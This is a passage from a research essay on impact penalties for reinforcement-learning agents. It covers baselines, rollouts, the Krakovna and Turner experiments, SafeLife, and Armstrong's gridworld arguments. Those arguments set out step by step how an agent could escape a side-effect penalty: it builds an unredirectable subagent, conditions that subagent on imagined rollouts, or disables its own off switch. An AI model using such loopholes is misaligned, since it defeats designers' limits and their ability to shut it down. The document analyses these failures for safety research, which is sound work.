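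The solution is to compare futures as well as present states. An inaction rollout predicts what will happen if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The penalty compares a rollout that starts after the agent's action with one that starts from the stepwise baseline. The vase travels along the belt and breaks in the first rollout but stays in place in the second, so the robot incurs a penalty as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

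Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later time, which is simple but misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead use every later step, with a weight that shrinks with distance. If V(k) is the value of the state k steps into the rollout, the rollout value is

RV = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ V(k)

Suppose the vase breaks two steps after the robot puts it on the belt, and until then the robot can still rescue it without losing any options. With undiscounted reachability, the two rollouts have the same values at steps 0 and 1 and differ from step 2 onwards. The penalty is therefore γ² times the penalty for breaking the vase immediately, or 81% of it if γ = 0.9.

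Rollouts also affect how heavily an agent is penalized for disabling its off switch. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two turns, and the only auxiliary reward gives 1 for each turn the agent is on. If the agent does nothing this turn, it could still disable the switch on the next, and its attainable utility already includes that possibility. Turner and colleagues therefore calculate a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch now, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their usual discount factor of 0.996. In a rollout the agent keeps doing nothing, so the shutdown happens and the penalty reflects the larger difference.

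However, a rollout works well only if the inaction it assumes is sensible. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an AI driver that spills coffee in the car on a winding road. Since the car would crash anyway if the AI did nothing, the spill adds no damage and incurs no penalty. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a worse possibility, in which the agent concludes that taking its hands off the wheel is its least disruptive option. Continuing to follow the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define in advance for every task.

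### The tradeoff between delayed effects and offsetting

Even with rollouts and a harmless no-op, the stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to undo the side effects it has caused. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to a shop. In the rollout, the door stays open and strangers might walk in, so the agent receives a single penalty. On the next turn, the open door is part of the baseline. Closing it would not cancel that penalty, so the agent leaves it open.

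The same thing can happen with much higher stakes. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, then continues at a constant speed unless the agent brakes. Ahead, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the car accelerates, the rollout predicts a collision, and the agent is penalized for it whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so hitting the pedestrian incurs no further penalty, while braking departs from the default and probably incurs one.

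The initial inaction baseline gives the right incentive in both cases. If the agent had never acted, the door would be closed and the pedestrian alive, so closing the door and braking keep the penalty down. But the same incentive made the robot put the vase back on the belt. A baseline that encourages an agent to undo its delayed effects also encourages it to undo its successes, and the same holds for discouraging them.

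The two differ in whether the effect belongs to the task, and the task reward can indicate this. If the robot earns a reward on every turn that the vase is safe, instead of once for the rescue, it loses all the later rewards by putting the vase back. If those rewards are large enough, they outweigh the penalty, and the designers can use the initial inaction baseline. If the designers can't change the reward and the agent earns it only rarely, they can restart the baseline each time the agent earns it. The rescued vase then becomes part of the new starting point.

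With this solution, the reward function has to specify more, but designers only need to describe what the agent should achieve, which they can foresee. The solution also complicates learning, because standard reinforcement learning works best when the current state contains everything relevant. The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, but the initial inaction baseline depends on how much time has passed since the start. Designers could get round this by picking one state at random from the initial rollout and using it as the baseline throughout.

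### Testing measures and baselines together

In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of the measures and baselines. They used tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimated action values and updates it after each move. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. They averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the unwanted one.

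The sushi world tested for interference and the vase world for offsetting. In a third world, a box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, from which nobody could retrieve it, or a slightly longer route by pushing it sideways. Relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure produced the following results.

| World | Unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
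|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the dish off the belt | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Putting the vase back | Passes | Fails in most versions | Passes |
| Box | Pushing the box into the corner | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The exception in the vase world was undiscounted relative reachability counting only losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version does not penalize it and the robot has nothing to offset. The attainable-utility measure counting only losses sometimes avoided offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to the learning process not having settled.

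The simple penalty on failing to get back to the baseline scored 0 in the box world with every baseline, because moving the box in either direction already incurred the maximum penalty. But it passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline, where the better measures failed. The robot could never return exactly to the start, so the penalty was always 1, whether or not it interfered. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a DeepMind blog post that summarises this work, compares the effect to a penalty for each move.

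An agent without any penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so the penalties caused the failures there. A penalty prevented damage only in the box world. The experiment shows how each design behaves at its best, because Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight separately for each penalty and world, from eight values between 0.1 and 300, by looking at the score for desired behaviour. Designers of a real system would not have that score. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

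Another test gave the agent an off switch it could disable. With the initial inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those also penalized for gains left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues could not run their stepwise version in this test because their method of calculating rollouts assumed a deterministic environment.

### AUP in five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds they designed, partly borrowing from earlier work. In Options, the agent could wedge a crate in a corner. In Damage, it could bump into a person pacing back and forth. Correction had an off switch, Offset had a vase on a conveyor belt, and in Interference the agent could stop a pallet on its way to a person. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing. It earned 1 for completing the task and scored −2 for the side effect, a penalty it could not see.

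Each trial used 30 random auxiliary rewards, each of which assigned every state a number between 0 and 1. The agent learned the Q-values for all of them over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. The full version of AUP then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model and used rollouts. Turner and colleagues compared it with relative reachability, an ordinary Q-learning agent and versions of AUP that each lacked one feature.

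| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model or rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, initial inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
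| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The failures match the faults described above. The starting-state version blocked the pallet, the initial inaction version put the vase back, and the version without rollouts disabled the off switch. Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but Turner and colleagues had run it with the initial inaction baseline and counted only losses. They expect it to pass all five with their baseline and absolute differences. The table is therefore stronger evidence for those two choices than for auxiliary rewards.

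More surprisingly, five random rewards were enough to protect the crate in Options. If an agent's prospects for different goals were unrelated, designers would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect it. Turner and colleagues take the result as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together.

The tests also showed that the agent doesn't complete the task if the weight λ is too high. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer collect any auxiliary rewards. The penalty then equalled the scale, which made the agent's total for reaching the goal 1 − λ. The agent completes the task at λ = 0.67, where this total is 0.33, but never at any λ above 1, where the total is negative.

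### SafeLife

Gridworlds like these each have a few dozen states and one possible side effect. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife as a harder environment. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. These rules can produce stable patterns, oscillating patterns and patterns that travel across the board, so a small disturbance may spread.

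In Wainwright and Eckersley's test, an agent moves around a board and earns points for creating patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green cells don't affect its reward, and the test is whether it leaves them alone. The side-effect score measures how far cells would have to move to turn the final arrangement of green cells into the one that would have existed if the agent had done nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley say designers must not train agents on this score, because that would amount to putting green cells on a list of things to protect.

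Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, on boards with billions of possible states. Learning 30 random rewards would have taken far too long, so they used one. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent another million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, and 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty.

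The baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. Three of the four tasks had boards that stayed still unless the agent disturbed them. In the fourth, "spawners" kept creating new cells at random.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Higher | 27.8% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
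| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. Agents with this penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP agents when removing red cells and on the board with more green cells, but they consistently earned less reward. With spawners, where the board changes by itself, they usually earned none, which again shows the weakness of the starting-state baseline. AUP does better here because it penalises easily reversible changes only lightly, so the agent can move a crate out of its way and put it back.

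The result on the first task needs some caution because it was the only task on which Turner and colleagues had tuned the settings. In a separate sweep of settings on that task, the default version of AUP kept 98% of PPO's reward but still caused just over half of PPO's side effects. The agents in the main comparison were also tested on the same eight boards they had trained on. When agents in the sweep trained on a new board in every episode, each version of AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO, although side effects tended to increase with the number of boards.

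It is also unclear why AUP works. In the small gridworlds, using more auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects. In SafeLife, one auxiliary reward worked well, but four or eight worked poorly, which Turner and colleagues did not expect and could not explain. They suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the agent's prospects for almost any goal, and that one goal is therefore enough to detect it. They also suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn its task faster. They warn that AUP may miss effects far from the agent, because these barely change what the agent could achieve.

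None of these experiments let an agent build another agent. In the gridworlds, it could only move, push or block things, remove what it bumped into, or do nothing. In SafeLife, it could also create and destroy single cells next to it. The Game of Life can in principle support a computer made of cells, but Wainwright and Eckersley note that such structures are fragile and almost never arise by chance, and the first version of SafeLife has no tasks with more than one agent. The agent's own options were therefore a reasonable stand-in for everything its actions could lead to in all these worlds. This is no longer true when an agent can build a subagent, because the subagent can gain options that the main agent does not have.

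## Building a subagent without paying for it, early 2020

In early 2020 Armstrong wrote a series of blog posts on what happens to relative reachability, AUP and his own twenty billion questions when an agent can build another agent. His first example, in *Appendix*, is a gridworld small enough to work out every penalty by hand.

### The robot and the teleporters

A robot, A, stands in a very long corridor with a blue button at the far end. Its primary reward R0 is 1 if a robot presses the button by standing on it, and 0 otherwise. On each turn A can move one square in any direction, including diagonally, or do nothing. It can also use its arms on anything in the eight squares around it. Every three squares along the top of the corridor, an alcove contains a glowing square. A robot that reaches a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on. Teleporting stands for becoming very powerful,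 which the designers want to prevent.

The example uses a single auxiliary reward R, which gives Ω if the robot is ever on a red button. Nothing connects the red button to the corridor, so A can get there only by teleporting. A's attainable utility for R therefore shows how close A is to being able to teleport. If the nearest glowing square is k turns away, A needs k turns to reach it and one more to teleport to the red button, so its attainable utility is Ωγᵏ⁺¹.

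At the start, k = 2. With γ = 0.9, A's attainable utility is 0.9³Ω, or 0.729Ω. Its first move has the following effect.

| A's move | Turns to a teleporter afterwards | Attainable utility for R | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 0.729Ω | 0 |
| One step towards | 1 | 0.810Ω | 0.081Ω |
| One step away | 3 | 0.656Ω | 0.073Ω |

In general, a step towards a teleporter incurs a penalty of Ω(γᵏ − γᵏ⁺¹), and a step away incurs one of Ω(γᵏ⁺¹ − γᵏ⁺²). Armstrong gives these figures for both Krakovna's and Turner's versions of the penalty. Strictly, Turner's formula multiplies each by 0.9, because a Q-value counts time from before the move, but this doesn't change the argument.

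Suppose the weight ω is 1 and Ω is 20. A step towards a teleporter then incurs a penalty of 1.62 and a step away incurs 1.46, while the blue button is worth at most 1. A therefore stays exactly two moves from a teleporter along the whole corridor. It has to zigzag, since the alcoves are alternately one and two squares deep, but it reaches the button without gaining the power to teleport. This works partly because of the layout. If the only teleporters were at the two ends, walking down the corridor would change A's distance from them, and a large enough Ω would stop A from reaching the button.

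### The escape

Suppose the parts for a second robot lie within A's reach, and A assembles them into a subagent, SA, in a neighbouring square. A doesn't move while building, so its quickest way to the red button is still two steps and a jump, and its attainable utility stays at 0.729Ω. At each step, doing nothing would have given the same value, so the penalty is zero.

Once SA is running, A does nothing for ever. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if A had done nothing on its last step, so it matches the actual state and the penalty is zero, whatever SA does. SA walks to the nearest glowing square in two turns and teleports onto the blue button on the third.

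Armstrong concludes that A will build SA if walking to the button takes more than three turns longer than building SA. Suppose the walk takes 50 turns and building SA takes 5. With Ω = 20, A's three plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Turns to the button | Discounted R0 | Penalties, before discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A zigzags down the corridor | 50 | 0.005 | 0 |
| A uses a teleporter itself | 3 | 0.729 | 3.42 |
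| A builds SA, which uses a teleporter | 8 | 0.430 | 0 |

The penalty rules out the second plan and allows the third, although a robot gains the power to teleport in both.

The stepwise baseline deliberately does not penalize inaction, and Turner and colleagues list this among its advantages. Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that turn, so an A that idles for ever is in effect switched off. Armstrong had worried in 2015 about this situation, where pressing the off switch achieves little because the subagents carry on.

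The escape doesn't depend on measuring attainable utility either. Krakovna pointed out to Armstrong that the baseline was partly at fault, and he agreed in a post of 17 February 2020, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. An indexical penalty is defined by what this particular agent could do, while a non-indexical penalty, such as twenty billion questions, is defined by what the world is like. Both measure a distance between the actual state and a baseline state. If A does nothing under the stepwise baseline, the two states are the same and any distance between them is zero, unless the world is partly random. In that case the states can differ by chance, and the penalty partly measures the randomness.

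Designers could try to block the escape by forbidding A to idle, but A could move back and forth between two squares that are equally far from a teleporter. SA can also control A's attainable utility directly. If the penalty covers only gains in power, SA can dismantle A, with A's help, since a dismantled A gains no power. If the penalty covers losses too, SA can first commit itself to teleporting to the red button within two turns of A asking. Asking takes one turn and complying takes two, the same three turns as A's own route, so A's attainable utility stays at 0.729Ω even after SA has dismantled it. A never asks, but the penalty depends only on whether it could.

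### Keeping the attainable utility constant

The stepwise penalty is no obstacle once SA exists, so A only has to avoid a large penalty for building it. Armstrong examined this step more carefully in a second gridworld, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (24 February 2020). Here the auxiliary reward R is 1 the first time *any* robot moves onto the red button, so SA can affect A's attainable utility just by existing. If SA could reach the button sooner than A, A's best policy for R would be to stand still and let SA press it, and A's attainable utility would rise. If SA could get in A's way, A's attainable utility would fall. Either change would trigger a penalty.

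A avoids both by assembling SA without legs and programming it to do nothing on its first two turns and whatever A likes after that. A attaches the legs and switches SA on only after this is done. The robots start next to each other and have the same set of moves, so with a two-turn head start A can always reach the red button first. A's best policy for R is still to walk there, by a route of the same length as before. Switching SA on therefore changes nothing that the penalty measures.

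A has to settle SA's program early and make it hard to change. If SA were almost finished and still easy to reprogram, A could quickly turn it to pursuing R, and this new option might count as a gain in power.

A fixed wait suits a small board. For the general case Armstrong replaced it with a condition. Suppose A can build SA in a single action, and SA can see which policy A is following. SA's program for its first turn is to take itself apart if A has started to pursue an auxiliary reward, and otherwise to get on with the task. The penalty for building compares Q_R(s, build) with Q_R(s, ∅), and both values assume that A will pursue R from the next turn onwards. Under that assumption SA takes itself apart, which leaves A where it would have been had it done nothing. Hence

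Q_R(s, build) = Q_R(s, ∅)

for every auxiliary reward R, and the penalty is zero however many auxiliary rewards the designers choose. SA doesn't literally have to dismantle itself. It can also help or hinder A by just the right amount to leave the value unchanged, and since it can see which reward A is pursuing, it has to get the balance right for only one reward at a time.

While A is idle, SA must not serve any auxiliary reward better than A could by pursuing that reward itself. Otherwise, A could best obtain the reward by leaving SA alone, and the attainable utility would rise after all. A reader of the illustrated post concluded that an agent can achieve an auxiliary goal without a penalty by building a subagent slightly worse at it than the agent itself and letting it run. The restriction doesn't hinder SA in the teleporter world, because SA has no use for the red button.

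Another reader worried that the program was circular, since SA's behaviour depends on which of A's actions would be best for R, and which action is best depends on how SA will behave. Armstrong replied that A wrote SA's program and can therefore predict SA's response, and that SA could run the same calculation to check what A was doing. A could even let SA read its mind. The reader objected that this breaks the usual assumption that an agent is sharply separated from its environment. Armstrong's simpler answer was to program SA to get out of the way whenever A starts moving. Walking to the red button is then clearly A's best policy for R, and SA doesn't have to work out what A intends. This works in a gridworld, where the best policy for R is obvious from a single step. With thousands of auxiliary rewards, one step could be consistent with many of them, and SA would need much better information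 about A.

A reader who had summarised the first post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, raised a similar doubt. The reader asked why having to keep A's attainable utility constant wouldn't heavily constrain SA, since weakening A, for instance, should itself incur a large penalty. Armstrong answered that SA has the same goal as A, including the penalty, but that the penalty still refers to A. SA can become as strong as it likes and then adjust A's prospects up or down to keep A's attainable utility constant. In a later comment, he said that SA seemed to need no constraint at all after its first action.

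### Why most rollouts fail

These calculations look only one turn ahead, but a subagent acts later. Rollouts are designed to catch such delayed effects. The penalty then compares two imagined futures, one starting from the actual state and one from the baseline. In both, A follows a policy that Armstrong calls π₀, and whether the rollouts catch the subagent's effects depends on that policy.

Suppose that π₀ is "walk east". A can give SA a program with two clauses:

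- While A follows π₀, preserve A's ability to obtain R, and otherwise do as you please.
- As soon as A departs from π₀, do as you please.

The penalty covers only the imagined futures, in which A walks east. In them, SA preserves A's options at every turn, so the two futures have the same values for R and the penalty for building SA is zero. In reality A stands still. SA can tell from A's first turn that it isn't in one of the imagined futures, and the second clause then frees it from preserving A's options.

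The program relies on A acting differently from what the rollout assumes. If π₀ is inaction, A idles both in the rollout and in reality, so SA can't tell the two apart and will act the same way in both.

A might try to create a difference by giving a signal. In the first version of the post, A seems to have released SA by spinning on the spot, and a reader called Gurkenglas found the flaw. On the turn when A spins, the penalty compares a future in which A spun and then waited with one in which A only waited. SA moves all over the board in the first future and behaves itself in the second, so the signal incurs the penalty that A had avoided when it built SA. Armstrong corrected the post, and the final version exempts inaction rollouts from the argument.

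### Inaction rollouts

With an inaction rollout, the penalty on the turn when A completes SA compares a future in which SA is running and A idles with one in which SA is unfinished and A idles. A does intend to idle, so the first future is what will actually happen, and the penalty measures SA's real behaviour from then on against a world in which A stopped acting just before SA was complete. This is almost the initial inaction baseline, except that A's imagined inactivity begins at SA's creation instead of at the start of the episode, which, as Armstrong noted, gives A slightly more control. SA's remaining freedom therefore depends on the results for the initial inaction baseline. In the teleporter world, SA is not free to press the red button but is still free to learn to teleport.

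One reader disputed the equivalence, because under the stepwise baseline the two futures always diverge at A's latest step rather than at a fixed point in the past. That is true of an agent that keeps acting, but Armstrong answered that this one stops, so no later step matters. He also concluded from the exchange that designers should use the same policy for the baseline and the rollout, because the loophole for general rollouts appears when the two policies differ.

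The same reasoning applies to rollouts that assume A's actual policy. Lindner and colleagues recommended research on such rollouts in 2021 to solve a different problem. In an inaction rollout, an agent can jump but can't prepare for its landing, so the predicted future may be far worse than the one the agent has planned. Rolling out the agent's current policy would fix this. But once A has built SA, A's current policy is to do nothing, so the rollout is again an inaction rollout.

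How far the rollout extends also matters. Turner and colleagues' planning agents calculated rollouts only up to the ninth time step, so a subagent told to sit still until the tenth would look inert. Their simpler, model-free agent used no rollouts and had no protection even against a subagent that acted immediately. Krakovna and colleagues count every later step with a shrinking weight, so waiting doesn't help. If SA waits m turns, the penalty for its effects and the reward for the task both shrink by a factor of γᵐ.

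### Krakovna's objection and Armstrong's reply

In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna said she saw little point in studying subagents under a stepwise baseline without rollouts, since that baseline misses every delayed effect, including the smashing of the vase on the conveyor belt, which involves no subagent. She is right that the penalty can also collapse without a subagent. But the vase's fall has one foreseeable result, and a subagent can pursue the whole task and respond to whatever it meets, so much more can go unpenalized because of the same gap.

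Her main argument was that even inaction rollouts impose no penalty for building SA in the teleporter example, because the auxiliary reward R counts only A's own arrival at the red button and SA never goes there. If R counted any robot and SA did press the red button, the rollout would include that event and A would incur a penalty.

The example shows how large it could be. Suppose SA reaches the red button on its third turn and R gives Ω once, when the first robot arrives. With SA in the rollout, A's attainable utility is 0.729Ω, 0.81Ω, 0.9Ω and Ω on successive turns, then 0 because the reward has gone. Without SA, it stays at 0.729Ω. Krakovna and colleagues' formula gives a rollout value of 0.292Ω with SA and 0.729Ω without. The difference is 0.437Ω, or about 8.7 if Ω is 20, far more than the blue button is worth.

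Krakovna concluded that an agent can avoid the penalty only for subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards. Designers choose those rewards, so they can include one that any subagent is bound to achieve. Her example was a reward for reaching any state other than the one before SA's creation. If nothing else changes, the rollout without SA stays in that state forever, while the rollout with SA leaves it at least once.

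Armstrong's first reply was that such a reward requires designers to identify what a subagent is, which he considered an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem. Krakovna answered that designers only need to recognise the starting state, not tell the other states apart. Her argument is stronger here, because her reward doesn't mention subagents.

His second reply was that, to deter A, the penalty for building SA has to be larger than the penalty for the alternatives. Doing nothing for ever would always incur a smaller penalty, but designers don't want an agent that does nothing, so they will set the penalty's weight low enough for it to act. Anything useful will probably incur some penalty. After building SA, A incurs no further penalty, and an intelligent subagent can control the auxiliary rewards far more precisely than A could by ordinary means. Armstrong thought it plausible that building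 SA would have a lower penalty, or a higher reward, than any safe way of doing the task.

Krakovna's own example illustrates his point. Her reward is for leaving the starting state, which A also does by taking one harmless step down the corridor. Walking and building the subagent therefore incur the same extra penalty, so the comparison between them doesn't change. Designers would need a penalty that applies to SA but not to walking, and a reward that every action triggers can't provide one. In the table of plans above, the subagent is ahead by about 0.42, so the penalty would have to be at least that large after discounting.

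Krakovna agreed that the comparison was necessary. She had wanted to show only that A doesn't escape the penalty by building SA, and that the penalty will reflect whatever SA does in the rollout. She also saw a reason A might build SA anyway. Inaction rollouts can penalise a driver for every turn of the wheel on a winding road, but an agent that hands over to SA is penalised once and then does nothing. She considered this a general flaw in inaction rollouts that researchers needed to fix.

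Another commenter complained that Armstrong assumed A gains by building SA. Armstrong replied that A only needs to increase its total, R0 minus the penalty, and that a penalty is designed to hinder A, so spending a few turns to get rid of it should usually increase that total.

Krakovna showed that, with inaction rollouts and well-chosen auxiliary rewards, an agent will incur a penalty for building a subagent that changes the wrong things. Armstrong showed that designers would have to compare this penalty with that of the best honest plan, but his claim that the subagent would incur the smaller one is a judgement of plausibility. Neither of them calculated both penalties for anything larger than a toy world, and which is smaller could vary by task.

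### What the escape requires

A must be rewarded for what SA does. A reader of the first post asked how A could benefit from SA standing on the blue button, and Armstrong confirmed that R0 rewards any robot being there. He added that if A itself had to be on the button, SA could suitably cripple A and carry it there. The assumption is natural for most tasks, since a designer who wants a box moved will usually reward the box's new position, regardless of who moved it.

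A must also be able to commit to inaction. The stepwise penalty is zero only on turns when A does nothing, or something equivalent to nothing. If A has to keep acting, for example because the task needs something that only A can do, each of those actions can be penalized again. SA might reduce these penalties by adjusting A's prospects, but that would take effort.

The most demanding requirement is that A can build SA and program it reliably. The same reader pointed out that Armstrong had expanded A's abilities without saying so. A now makes requests to SA and gives it programs whose behaviour depends on past events. Armstrong agreed that this was worth stating, though he considered it part of A's ability to manipulate anything in the neighbouring squares. Outside a gridworld, SA would have to follow its conditions exactly, even in situations that never arise and that A therefore can't test.

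The general construction also treats building the subagent as a single action. In reality it would take many, and any of them might change what A could achieve, for instance by using up materials or leaving a half-finished machine that A could use for something else. Armstrong considered this the part of his argument most open to criticism. He argued that the construction works in some cases and that nobody has proved it impossible in the rest, so a superintelligent agent would probably find a way. That is a reason not to rely on the penalty against such an agent, but it gives little evidence about whether a more limited agent could find one.

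## What a subagent can and cannot evade

Under the initial inaction baseline, A can't cancel the penalty by doing nothing, because SA can still move the world away from the baseline. Inaction rollouts have nearly the same effect once A has finished building SA. In February 2020, Armstrong found that a subagent lets A become stronger than a penalty on its power should allow, but doesn't let A become weaker.

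### The red button

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong uses the same gridworld as for the stepwise baseline. The only auxiliary reward, R, is again for the first robot to reach the red button, which lies eight moves from A. R0 is 1 the first time a robot moves onto a blue button to the east. Nothing in this world changes unless A acts, so the baseline state is always the starting state. With γ = 0.9, A's attainable utility there is 0.9⁸ = 0.43. At first, Armstrong penalises only gains:

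D = max(V(s) − 0.43, 0)

where V(s) is A's attainable utility for R in the actual state s.

Two corridors lead to the blue button. The short one takes nine turns but passes within one move of the red button. At that point, A's attainable utility would be 0.9 and the penalty 0.47. The long, winding one takes 28 turns and stays at least eight moves from the red button until it reaches a one-way door just before the blue button. A robot that goes through the door can't return to the red button. If the weight ω is high, A will therefore take the long corridor.

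SA can take the short one. When SA is one move from the red button, it could step onto the button and collect 0.9. But V(s) measures what A could bring about, and A is still where it started, eight moves away. A's attainable utility is still 0.43, the same as in the baseline, so the penalty is zero. If A needs five turns to build SA, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Turns to the blue button | Discounted R0 | Largest penalty on one turn |
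|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the short corridor | 9 | 0.387 | 0.47 |
| A takes the long corridor | 28 | 0.052 | 0 |
| A builds SA, which takes the short corridor | 14 | 0.229 | 0 |

Building SA is better than taking the long corridor as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

Armstrong then removes the one-way door. The last part of the long corridor is now within eight moves of the red button, so A incurs penalties there too, while SA's walk still incurs none. Building SA now has a clearly lower penalty than any plan in which A presses the blue button itself. Armstrong and Krakovna had disagreed about how these two penalties would compare. This example is limited evidence, because Armstrong designed the world and used only one auxiliary reward.

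### Giving up control

The escape works only if A can't direct SA. Suppose SA is one move from the red button and would step onto it if A shouted "go south!" A's best policy for R would then be to shout, so its attainable utility would rise to 0.9 and it would incur the same penalty of 0.47 as if it stood there itself. An obedient SA would have to take the long corridor to avoid this. Armstrong explains that if A totally controls SA, SA's actions are really A's, and A's attainable utility includes them. A penalty on gains in power therefore gives A a reason to build a subagent it can't redirect afterwards.

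SA still faces some restrictions. Suppose the red button lies in the middle of the short corridor, so that any robot taking that route must step on it. If A programs SA to go that way, A's best policy for R is to wait for SA to arrive. A's attainable utility rises from 0.9⁷ to 1 as SA approaches, and the penalties over those eight turns add up to 2.25 before discounting. The blue button is worth at most 1, so with ω = 1 this is a poor plan. A does better by sending SA down the long corridor. Even without the one-way door, SA incurs no penalty there, because it never steps on the red button.

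A has to avoid gaining the ability to trigger the reward, while SA only has to avoid triggering it. For example, let R′ be a version of the reward that a robot triggers only by staying on the red button for an odd number of turns. SA can cross the button without triggering R′ by staying for two turns. A would be penalized for doing the same, because its attainable utility depends on what would happen if it pursued R′, and an agent pursuing R′ would leave after one turn.

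In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong summarised this by saying that attainable utility roughly becomes his earlier "twenty billion questions" penalty on changes in the expected values of many facts about the world.

### Excess power

Armstrong also gave a general argument that doesn't depend on the layout of a gridworld. He compared what A could achieve to what A and SA could achieve if they both wanted the same thing.

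Let a be a policy for A and b a policy for SA, and let v(a, b) be the expected reward for R from the actual state if they follow those policies. SA can see A's policy, and SA's program determines its response σ(a) to each policy a. V(s′) is A's attainable utility in the baseline state s′. A can't affect V(s′), because the baseline is what would have happened without A's actions.

Armstrong defines excess power as attainable utility in the actual state minus its value in the baseline state. For A, this is

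P_A = max over a of v(a, σ(a)) − V(s′)

and for the pair it is

P_pair = max over a and b of v(a, b) − V(s′).

In P_A, only A's policy can vary freely, and SA responds as A programmed it to. In P_pair, both policies can vary. Every combination that counts towards P_A also counts towards P_pair, so P_pair is never smaller than P_A. When SA stands next to the red button in the gridworld, P_A is 0 and P_pair is 0.47.

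The penalty applies some function f to the excess power for each auxiliary reward, multiplies each result by a positive weight and adds them up. The total is called D_A if it uses P_A and D_pair if it uses P_pair. Designers can calculate D_A. They would prefer to limit D_pair, but they can't define it without first specifying what counts as a subagent. Armstrong therefore asks when a limit on D_A also limits D_pair.

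It does if the penalty covers only losses, as in relative reachability. Then f(P) = max(−P, 0), which never increases when P increases. Since P_pair ≥ P_A for every auxiliary reward, f(P_pair) ≤ f(P_A) for each one, and the weighted sum gives

D_pair ≤ D_A.

If A can still do something, A and SA together can do it too. The proof depends only on f, so it holds whether the values measure rewards or the reachability of states.

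If the penalty covers only gains, then f(P) = max(P, 0), which never decreases as P increases. The same reasoning now gives D_pair ≥ D_A, so D_A can be zero no matter how large D_pair is. In the red-button world, D_A is 0 and D_pair is 0.47.

A weaker limit remains. Let a* be the policy A actually follows. P_A uses the best of A's policies for R, and the best can't be worse than a*, so

v(a*, σ(a*)) − V(s′) ≤ P_A.

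The left side uses the reward that A and SA can expect from what they will actually do. If d is the penalty calculated from this reward instead of from P_A, then d ≤ D_A. A low D_A therefore limits what the two robots do, but not what they could do. This is why SA may walk past the red button but not onto it.

The remaining limit is looser than the one set by twenty billion questions. V(s′) is the reward A could have achieved from the baseline state by trying, which may be much more than it would have got by doing nothing. Suppose R gives 1 for every turn that a lamp is lit, and A could have switched the lamp on immediately. SA can then switch it on without a penalty, because the total reward is no higher than A could have achieved. Twenty billion questions would count the lit lamp as a change if the lamp was one of its variables and would otherwise have stayed dark. A penalty on gains alone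 also allows the reward to fall, so SA could break the lamp.

### The robot without legs

Armstrong illustrates the penalty on losses with another gridworld. The red button is now 15 moves from A, just off the long corridor, so A's attainable utility in the baseline is 0.9¹⁵ = 0.206. A incurs a penalty whenever its attainable utility falls below 0.206. It can walk down the long corridor without a penalty because it never gets more than 15 moves from the red button.

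If A has the parts for a complete second robot, it can send SA down the short corridor and wait at its starting place. A can still reach the red button as quickly as before, which is all the penalty requires, so this does not evade the penalty.

If the parts don't include legs, A has to give SA its own legs and can't move afterwards. If SA then acts independently, A will incur a penalty wherever SA goes. If SA stays away from the red button, A can't get it pressed, so A's attainable utility falls to zero and A incurs a penalty of 0.206 every turn. If SA goes straight to the red button and arrives within 15 turns, A's attainable utility rises on the way and there is no penalty at first. But R rewards only the first press, so once SA has pressed the button, A's attainable utility is zero and the penalty is again 0.206 every turn.

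The excess power in each gridworld shows the difference between the two penalties. In the second row below, SA has A's legs, ignores A's orders and stands ten moves from the red button, which it intends to leave alone.

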